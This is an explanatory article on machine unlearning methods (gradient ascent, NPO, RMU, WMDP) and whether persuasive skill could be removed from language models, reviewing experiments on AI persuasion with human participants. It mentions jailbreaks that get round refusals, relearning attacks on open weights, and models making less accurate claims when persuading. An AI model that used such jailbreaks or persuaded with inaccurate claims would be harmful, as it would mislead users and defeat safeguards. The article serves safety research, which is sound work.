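# Unlearning persuasion: whether a rhetorical skill can be removed from a language model

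## What machine unlearning does, and why persuasion is a different target from a fact

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge, skills or behaviours from a trained model while keeping the rest. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text well. No group of weights corresponds neatly to one book or web page, so a developer cannot delete a piece of knowledge like a file. Unlearning methods usually train the model a little further to try to undo the chosen part of what it learned.

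The idea of machine unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's data protection rules give people a right to have their personal data erased, and a company that has already trained a model on the data needs a way to comply. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes early work that aimed for an exact result, a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted records. One scheme split the training data into shards and trained a sub-model on each, so that a deletion required retraining only the sub-models trained on the deleted record. Developers have to build such schemes in before training starts, and retraining costs too much at the scale of modern language models, so later methods only approximate this result. The paper also distinguishes unlearning from pruning, which removes weights to shrink a network without targeting any particular knowledge, and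 from ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), which may suppress a behaviour but often damages unrelated abilities.

In 2024 safety researchers applied these methods to hazardous knowledge, especially in biology. Persuasion would be a different kind of target, because the ability to argue a case is not tied to any one subject and is useful to a charity, a lawyer or a fraudster. Whether unlearning could remove it from a model depends first on how the methods work, because they have requirements that a body of facts meets fairly well and a skill may not.

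### The forget set, the retain set and the joint loss

The common methods start from two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some text. Unlearning uses one loss for each collection and adds the two:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

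The factor λ sets how heavily training penalizes collateral damage, the loss of abilities that unlearning was meant to leave alone. If λ is close to zero, the model forgets quickly but may also lose the ability to write grammatically. If λ is very large, the model hardly changes.

Developers would ideally compare an unlearned model with an oracle, a model trained from the start without the unwanted material. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines the task as finding a model whose output distribution is as close as possible to the oracle's. Developers can rarely afford to train an oracle for a large model, so in practice they rely on two tests instead, one of what should be gone and one of what should remain.

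The simplest forget loss runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises log p(y|x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set. Gradient difference does the same and adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = (average of log p(y|x) over the forget set) − λ · (average of log p(y|x) over the retain set)

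Minimising this makes the forget texts improbable and keeps the retain texts probable. The weakness is that the logarithm in the first term has no lower limit. It is about −0.7 at a probability of one half and about −13.8 at one in a million, and the loss keeps falling for as long as training continues. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. When they ran gradient ascent on its own, the model's general usefulness fell quickly to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. They explain the collapse with a simple classifier. Even after the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted label, each further step changes its weights by about as much as the last, so the weights keep moving away from their starting values at a constant speed.

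Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats every forget example as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Then

L_NPO = average over the forget set of (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

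where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. As r approaches zero the loss approaches zero too, and it can go no lower. Differentiating the formula shows the effect on training: NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, with each example's push multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). At the start r is 1 and the multiplier is 1. With β set to 1, an example that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability has a multiplier of about 0.02, so training leaves it more or less alone. As β shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

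Zhang and colleagues prove that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower under NPO. They also tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, some of whom the model must forget. Earlier methods struggled to forget even a tenth of the authors, while NPO combined with a retain loss gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half.

A third method ignores the model's output and works on its internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. At the start the developer picks a random direction u, which stays fixed, and a scale c. For each token t, write M_new(t) for the activations at one chosen layer of the model under change, and M_old(t) for those of a frozen copy of the original.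 The two losses are squared distances:

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

RMU pushes the model's activations on forget text towards one large, meaningless vector that is of little use to the later layers, while keeping the activations on retain text where they were. Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which keeps the compute low enough for larger models.

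Ren and colleagues sort these methods by their intended effect, classing gradient ascent and NPO as removal-intended and RMU as suppression-intended. Suppression hides an ability that the weights still hold, whereas removal leaves nothing behind that would speed the ability's return. However, their survey reviews evidence that many removal-intended methods behave like suppression.

### WMDP and the unlearning of hazardous knowledge

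Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that has shaped the field. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which academics and technical consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions avoid the most dangerous material and cover its precursors, neighbouring topics and components. Li and colleagues reason that a model that fails these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too. They checked this with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

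The forget set for biology was research papers from the PubMed database, and for cybersecurity it was passages from documents on the code-hosting site GitHub. Neither set included the test questions, so the method had to generalise from texts about a field to questions about it. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. For the retain set, they first gathered harmless texts from the same subjects, but found that RMU did better with general Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the forget set tended to restore what the model had just lost.

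The first results below show the percentage of correct answers that three openly available models gave before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

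An older method, LLMU, left Zephyr at 59.5 on biology and cut its MMLU score to 44.7, so it removed far less of the targeted knowledge and did far more damage to the rest. To check whether unlearning had only hidden the knowledge, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards got answers from the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. This trial covered two prompts.

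RMU sharply lowered scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to its targets, both of which include plenty of harmless introductory material. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than erase it, because it changes only three layers.

The basic approach is still in use in late 2026. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a newer method, UUE, and tests it with WMDP's documents as the forget set, Wikipedia text as the retain set and RMU as a baseline. UUE reached lower WMDP accuracy than RMU with slightly higher MMLU accuracy, on Zephyr-7B again and on the smaller Phi-1.5B. This is progress on the original measure, but both models are far smaller than the ones companies now sell. Making unlearning last is harder, since unlearned knowledge has often come back after brief retraining.

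### A question about a pathogen and a letter to a neighbour

A user might ask a model which of four laboratory techniques produced a certain change in a pathogen. Another might ask for a short letter urging a neighbour to vote, and the model could write: "The polls at the school stay open until nine on Thursday. Last time, 31 votes decided our ward. I'm walking down at six if you'd like company."

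The method for unlearning the answer to the pathogen question is fairly clear. A researcher can find the papers that contain the answer and put them in the forget set. General encyclopaedia text makes a workable retain set because it covers other topics and uses different vocabulary. The question is multiple choice, with one right answer among four options, so a computer can score the result in seconds.

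The letter gives the same researcher much less to target. Its first sentence is public information. The second would be unremarkable in a local newspaper, and it persuades only because the writer chose it for a reader who may think that one vote makes no difference. The third is a friendly offer. None of the words is hazardous. Gradient difference, given this letter as a forget example, would lower the probability of all of it, including the closing time. RMU would push the activations of ordinary English words towards c·u, while the retain loss penalized changes to the activations of many of the same words in other texts. The separation by vocabulary that helped RMU in biology is mostly missing here, and RMU has already given a weak result on toxic language, which, like persuasion, is more a manner of writing than a subject.

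A more careful design would pair each persuasive text with a neutral one that states the same facts, and put the neutral version in the retain set. The two losses would then cancel on shared facts, such as the closing time, and differ on the persuasive appeal. This might work, but it would need pairs on many subjects, since a model that could no longer write persuasively about voting might still argue well for a vaccine, a pension scheme or a second-hand car. Training could also pick up a simpler difference between the two halves, such as one half consisting of letters.

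Scoring is as difficult as selection. A four-option test could ask which rhetorical device a sentence uses, but a model could fail it and still write a moving appeal, or pass it and write a dull one. Li and colleagues note a similar gap in their own benchmark, WMDP, where a high-scoring model may still lack the reasoning needed to combine its knowledge. Persuasion depends almost entirely on combining knowledge. Measuring it directly requires human participants, because the persuasive effect is the average change in people's stated attitudes compared with a control group.

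The difference between biology and persuasion is one of degree. Biology has no clean boundary between what to remove and what to keep either, as the damage to virology shows, but a researcher could at least say where that boundary should be.

### Facts, tendencies and skills

Researchers commonly divide the targets of unlearning into facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a LessWrong forum post about several hundred small experiments, lists deceptiveness, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the tendencies its authors most want to remove. They expect these to be harder than facts to separate from a model's general capabilities.

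Some abilities, such as programming, cannot be reduced to a list of facts and are not inclinations to do anything. Persuasion is both a skill and a propensity. The skill is how well the model argues for something when asked, across many subjects. The propensity is how readily it argues for things at all, including when the user only wanted information.

A model's propensity to persuade and its skill at persuasion can change independently. A model that declines every request for a campaign letter has a low propensity but may have lost no skill, and another may agree to every request but write weak letters. Counting persuasion attempts, meaning responses that argue for a position whether or not anyone is moved, tracks propensity. Tracking skill requires measuring persuasive effect in models that do make the attempt. Lowering propensity may be enough if the worry is that an assistant will quietly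 steer its users, but if the worry is a propagandist who asks for help and takes some trouble to get it, unlearning should target the skill.

Unlearning experiments can easily blur this distinction, as the comments on the LessWrong post show. One author remarked there that simple methods such as gradient ascent are much like ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for bad behaviour. A commenter agreed but objected that "unlearning" is a misleading name for training a model to do less of something, and the author granted that the word might mislead. The objection applies directly to persuasion. A forget set of requests for persuasive letters, each paired with a good letter, teaches the model to treat such letters as improbable replies. The model might do this by losing the skill or simply by answering with something else, and the loss function would not distinguish the two.

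The post's main finding concerns selectivity, which means changing only what needs to change. Researchers trained a model to make "Paris" a less likely completion of "The capital of France is". "Rome" also became a less likely completion of "The capital of Italy is", with a drop about 75 per cent as large. The researchers think the model had mostly lost the meaning of the English word "capital" in that context. There are many ways to make an answer improbable, and training takes the easiest, even if it damages something the model needs elsewhere. The post's remedy, Disruption Masking, updates a weight only if its gradients for forgetting and retaining have the same sign. The usual approach does the damage first and then repairs it by training on the retain set, which is less efficient and leaves some of the damage in place.

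If unlearning one capital city can damage a model's knowledge of another, unlearning persuasion, a skill used in most human writing, could damage much more. Disruption Masking would offer some protection but might make the unlearning less effective. Where persuading and explaining use the same weights, the mask would block many of the updates needed to unlearn persuasion, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

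### Unlearning and untraining

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. Let D be the full training data, S the forget set, and A(D) the model that training on D produces. The goal of untraining is A(D without S), the model that would have resulted from training without the examples in S. If those examples illustrate some behaviour, and S_full is every example of that behaviour in D, the goal of unlearning is A(D without S_full), a model trained on no examples of the behaviour.

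They illustrate this with a model that has learned to recognise shapes, and a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the circles, because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the star, because stars were rare. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it fails on all circles and stars.

As with the circles, a model trained on everything except one persuasive letter to a neighbour would write that letter about as well as a model trained on it too, so perfect untraining would barely change the model. Triantafillou and colleagues make the general point that when a model has not memorised an example, untraining it should change nothing, while unlearning it may require a large change. They also discuss a finding that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target sentence but still produced paraphrases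 of it. That might count as success for a privacy request about one exact text, but it would be a failure for persuasion, because the model could still make the same appeal in other words.

Removing persuasion is therefore an unlearning problem, but it fits even that definition poorly. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which a well-defined part of the training data could be removed. General capabilities may not qualify. Their example is edge detection, a vision system's ability to find the outlines of objects, which can arise from almost any picture. They do not discuss persuasion, but it seems to fall between edge detection and toxic language, which a classifier can at least try to identify. S_full would have to include advertisements and sermons, and probably also court judgments, product reviews, grant applications and a large share of private email.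 An oracle model trained without all of that would differ from the original in far more than its ability to persuade, and it is doubtful that anyone would want it as the standard.

Some evidence suggests that unlearning can extend beyond the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work in which a model that had unlearned the steps of a theft also became less able to give the steps for making a bomb, which was not in its forget set. The researchers who found this suspect that harmful answers of different kinds are related inside the model. If persuasive answers are related in the same way, unlearning them on a few dozen subjects might carry over to the rest. But the model may instead have become less willing to give harmful instructions in general, which would be a change of propensity.

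### Why anyone would want removal rather than refusal

Developers already train most deployed models to refuse some requests. Refusal training takes few resources and leaves the ability intact for permitted uses. Li and colleagues give the standard argument against relying on it, which is that users have found many jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, and these give access to abilities that unlearning would have removed. Filtering the training data has a related weakness, because someone can restore the missing material by fine-tuning.

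The argument is strongest where a developer releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can then train the refusals away. Early work on unlearning did little to address this case. Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that a company keeps on its own servers, with unlearning applied as the last step before serving them to customers. They state that their work does not address relearning in openly released models. Relearning is a bigger problem for a skill such as persuasion than for a rare fact, because the training material is widely available. A person could reteach a model persuasion from old campaign leaflets, but would need specialist papers to reteach it virology.

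Even without attacks, refusal suits persuasion poorly because many ordinary requests are also requests for persuasion. A model can recognise most questions about weaponising a pathogen, but a rule strict enough to catch propaganda would also refuse many requests to polish a cover letter or enliven a speech. Removing the skill would make the model worse at these tasks too. For dual-use knowledge in general, Li and colleagues propose structured access, in which most customers get the unlearned model and approved ones get the original. This seems more practical for virology than for persuasion, which almost everyone uses in ordinary writing.

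The same commenter on LessWrong made the sceptical case. If developers want a model that does not behave badly, and can recognise bad behaviour when they see it, they can penalise it directly and don't need unlearning. If they want a model that cannot relearn the behaviour, they have to say what information unlearning should remove. The author replied that refusals tend to break when a developer modifies the model further, so it is safer to remove the unwanted ability from the weights. For tendencies, resisting every possible retraining attack may be too much to ask, but the author considered it reasonable to aim to resist those that take few resources. This leaves open the question of what information to remove, which is the more troublesome of the two objections for persuasion. Experts can identify the dangerous information in virology, but nobody has yet identified a part of a model's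 language ability that serves only to make it persuasive.

No published experiment appears to have tried to unlearn persuasion or manipulation itself from a language model, though the field publishes quickly and an unpublished attempt may well exist. The closest is an informal trial that the same author described in the comments. It applied the selective technique to a model's tendency to make threats, which are one way of influencing people. The technique disrupted the model's handling of ordinary text less than the baseline method did. Deliberate retraining still brought the threats back, a little more slowly than with the baseline, and the author said that the trial needed more results.

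## Experiments with human participants on what makes a model persuasive

To remove a model's persuasive skill, a developer would need to know what in its output changes people's minds. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people read a model's text or talk with it and then report their attitudes. Several of these experiments changed the model's instructions, training, size or speed and measured the result, but none tried to make a model permanently less persuasive. Much of a model's persuasive effect seems to come from supplying relevant information quickly, which is also what most people want a language model to do.

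### Conversations on 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants' average final attitude with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

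Each model received one of eight instructions, picked at random. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and this moved attitudes by 8.34 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving them by 10.60 points, or 27 per cent more. Moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing, both did worse than the simplest instruction. Personalisation, which gave models information about a participant's opinions and background, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

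The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive through post-training, which follows a model's basic training in predicting text. First, they used supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The other method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's attitude. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for two openly available Llama models and an average of 0.63 points for commercial models. The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion weights, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

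Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the conversations, to see what the more persuasive ones had in common. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few instructions to compare, the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75 per cent among commercial models.

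The more persuasive conversations also tended to be less accurate. The fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models' claims more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same. Making a model more truthful therefore won't necessarily make it less persuasive.

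Newer models may make more claims without special training. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a more recent chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 for the same persuasion prompt in the *Levers* experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, though this was not a controlled comparison.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Information also seems to explain why models now persuade better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models instructed to provide information. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved attitudes, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and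 how many points further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one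 point, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers then made the AI's replies shorter and slower. The debaters had averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per reply, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. When the AI had to average about 55 words and wait 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 points and matched that of the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.7 to 1.6.

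Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it provided. The limits cut its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders.

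This is good evidence, but it does not isolate information as the cause. The limits changed message length, the delay between messages and the number of claims all at once, and there are only thirteen averages. The researchers also cannot tell whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will suit the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. For unlearning, it may matter more that the slowed-down AI, with short messages and a third of its usual claims, was still as persuasive as coached debating champions. The 4.2 points it lost came from limits that a company can impose on its own servers without changing the model's weights. Anyone who had the weights could ignore those limits.

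### Model size and coherence in single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues, and ran an experiment with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.77 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but the benefit of size shrank quickly. Some models with 7 to 13 billion weights were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models in the study, which are probably many times larger.

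To find out why size helped, the researchers gave each message up to three points, one each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged two points or fewer had no estimated persuasive effect. A message's length, readability and amount of moral or emotional language did not reliably predict its effect. After the researchers adjusted for the three-point score, the benefit of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The two commercial models already had perfect scores.

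This suggests that larger models wrote more persuasive messages mainly because they were better at completing the task. Hackenburg and colleagues advise caution about that explanation because they did not plan the analysis in advance and could not randomly assign size or coherence. It also does little to explain differences between models that all write coherently. Size may also matter more in conversation. In the later *Levers* experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with 1.59 points more attitude change.

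The three-point score would be useful in any test of unlearning, because a model that gradient ascent has reduced to gibberish will persuade nobody. A fall in persuasive effect would count as evidence of selective unlearning only if the model still wrote legibly, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side.

### Persuasion without facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to removing the ingredients of persuasion one at a time. They recruited US adults who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it. In the standard conversation, people's confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Confidence fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told GPT-4 to inform people and not to persuade them, but by only 3.8 points when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

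The content of the messages helps explain the difference. When instructed to inform, GPT-4 used about as much evidence as before but made much less effort to build rapport. In the version without facts, it used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Even the 3.8-point drop may overstate the effect of these techniques, because people in a second experiment who talked with a model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their confidence by 1.4 points.

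These results are discouraging for attempts to unlearn persuasion. Training a model to stop trying to persuade might resemble instructing it to inform, which left the persuasive effect intact. Unlearning emotional appeals and storytelling would remove techniques that seem to have contributed little. Withholding evidence and argument did reduce persuasion, but a model that could no longer provide them would be of little use for anything else.

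The experiment has limits as a guide to political persuasion. The evidence against most popular conspiracy theories is strong, so informative answers about them will usually push people in one direction, unlike informative answers about pension policy. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources, precision and reasoning together. Each comparison with the standard conversation could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the experiment could have missed smaller contributions from rapport or style.

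That last limit may explain an apparent conflict with the experiment on debaters. Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4 to be brief, which halved the length of its replies but made no detectable difference to their persuasiveness. However, the shorter replies still contained about two-thirds of the usual number of claims, whereas the limits on the AI in the debating experiment removed two-thirds of its claims and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the effect depends on the proportional change in the number of claims, as the logarithmic scale implies, removing a third of them would lower it by roughly 1.5 points, which Costello and colleagues would probably not have detected.

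### How much could be removed

If a model persuades mainly by supplying relevant, well-ordered information quickly, unlearning would have little or no separate skill to remove. A model that kept its general competence would also keep most of its persuasive effect.

This argument implies that models of similar general ability should be about equally persuasive, but they are not always. In the *Levers* experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training. On the opposing view, post-training adds persuasiveness beyond what general competence provides, and this addition is separable, so unlearning might remove it.

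The reward-model result gives less support than it appears to, because the gain came from selecting among replies that the small Llama model could already write, without changing its weights. Supervised fine-tuning, which did change those weights, added almost nothing. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025) on the publication of the *Levers* study in *Science*, Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". But the reward model was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the system as a whole was not small. A developer could remove this gain by switching the reward model off, but Llama could still produce the persuasive replies.

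The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is a better candidate for unlearning, because OpenAI's post-training presumably changed the weights. Some of that difference may come from the model's readiness to make many claims. The newer version made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and its claims were less accurate than the older version's. This readiness is a propensity that further training could plausibly reduce, although a user might bring it back with a well-chosen prompt. Even if unlearning reversed the whole change, GPT-4o would return to 8.62 points, about what the elite debaters achieved on different issues in the later experiments.

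Roughly a quarter to a third of a model's persuasive effect looks separable from its general competence. The lower estimate is based on the GPT-4o versions and the higher one on the small Llama model. Nobody has tested this by trying to remove that part of the effect, and the share could be larger in a model trained heavily for persuasion.

The experiments leave untested another possible target for unlearning, the ability to select evidence for one side, which is narrower than persuasion as a whole. In the political conversations, every model argued for one side, so its "information" was evidence selected to support a conclusion. A model that kept its knowledge but could only set out both sides evenly might change few minds on average. But a user could get around this by asking for the arguments on both sides and deleting half of the answer. Lawyers and reviewers also need the ability to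 select evidence for one side, and Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of model size, warn that training a model to be less persuasive could easily damage related abilities such as creative writing.

### Measuring a loss of persuasiveness

A direct test of unlearning would randomly assign people to three groups. One would talk with the original model, one with the unlearned model, and a control group would discuss a neutral topic with a model. The difference in average final attitude between the first two groups would show how much persuasiveness the model had lost, and the difference between the unlearned model's group and the control group would show how much it still had. Both models should get the most effective known instructions for persuading people, since a weak prompt could hide skill the unlearned model still has.

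The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's final attitudes, a measure of how widely they vary, and δ is the smallest difference between the models that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of size δ. Suppose that σ is 25 points, close to the 24.6 that Costello and colleagues recorded after their standard conversation. To detect a difference of 5 points, each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392 people. To detect a difference of 2 points, it needs 2,450.

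Asking people about their attitudes beforehand reduces the group sizes needed, because much of the variation comes from opinions they already held. If ratings before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ratings removes about half of the variance, so the groups could be about half as large, at roughly 200 and 1,250 people.

Showing that no persuasive effect remains takes more participants than showing that the effect has fallen. With 392 people in each group and no adjustment for earlier ratings, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±3.5 points. An unlearned model with an estimated effect of zero might therefore still move attitudes by 3.5 points, more than a third of the average effect in the *Levers* experiments. With 2,450 people in each group, the margin is about ±1.4 points. Participants in the debating experiments earned about £12 an hour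 and typically talked for 14 minutes, so the conversations alone would cost nearly £7,000 for a group of that size, and every further version of the model would need another group.

Researchers could save money by showing people fixed messages, but they would then need enough messages as well as enough participants. In the study of model size, the effects of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.42 points. With 30 messages from each model, as in that study, this variation alone would give a comparison between two models a margin of error of about 1.7 points, however many people read the messages.

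Persuasion also includes lasting changes in attitude and changes in behaviour, which a survey of attitudes straight after a conversation doesn't measure. In a follow-up to the debating experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By the formula above, detecting whether unlearning had halved that lasting effect would take almost 11,000 people per group. In another experiment by the same researchers, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The AI's instructions stressed what a donation would achieve, because earlier work had found that conversations dense with information did less to prompt political action than to change attitudes. An unlearned model that no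 longer changed people's views on policy might therefore still be good at raising money.

### Using another language model as the judge

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, but language models can do some of the evaluation. In the study of model size, GPT-4 agreed with human ratings of legibility, topic and direction 96 per cent of the time. In the *Levers* experiments, GPT-4o's counts of claims had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. A model can also count persuasion attempts, which is an easy way to measure propensity.

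Models are much worse at predicting whether a text will change someone's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The test used 3,016 pairs, each with one marked and one unmarked reply to the same post. When the models played the original poster and judged each reply, they were wrong between 41 and 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

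Some of these may not be real errors, since a reply could lack a mark because the poster never read it. But the errors also followed a pattern. People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links, but people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's wording. If unlearning made a model stick more closely to its user's words, a model judge might overrate it. Using several model judges would not solve the problem, because Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

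A judge trained on human responses can do better. The reward model in the *Levers* experiments was trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes in each person's attitude, and using it to choose responses made the Llama models more persuasive to new participants. But those conversations were with GPT-4o, so an unlearned model might score low because its style was rare in the training data, even if it had kept its skill. The risk would be greater if the developer used the scores to guide the unlearning, because training might produce text that scores badly and still convinces people. Such a judge could help a developer discard unpromising versions of a model without running an experiment on each one, but showing that a model had become less persuasive would still require testing it with people.

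## Toy models, probes and pruning: whether a skill can be cut out of a network

Part of a model's persuasive effect may be separable from its general competence, but a developer would still have to remove that part from the weights and leave the rest intact. This would be easiest if persuasion had its own neurons, the units in each layer that each compute one number. Experiments on small networks suggest that skills often share neurons, though how much they share varies by chance between networks. Even so, researchers have made language models fail standard tests of programming, school mathematics and individual foreign languages, often with little damage elsewhere. Persuasion is much harder to tell apart from ordinary writing than these skills are, and one of the most successful methods stops the model from answering without removing the skill.

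### A skill made of simpler skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on an artificial task for which they knew exactly how the skills depended on one another. The input is a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits, called control bits, determine which of the remaining digits, called task bits, are relevant. The network must output the parity of the relevant task bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 if an even number are.

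Suppose that there are three control bits and nine task bits. The first control bit selects the first three task bits, the second selects the next three, and the third selects the last three. If the task bits are 101 100 110, the correct answers are:

| Control bits | Relevant task bits | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 101 100 | 3 | 1 |
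| 111 | 101 100 110 | 5 | 1 |

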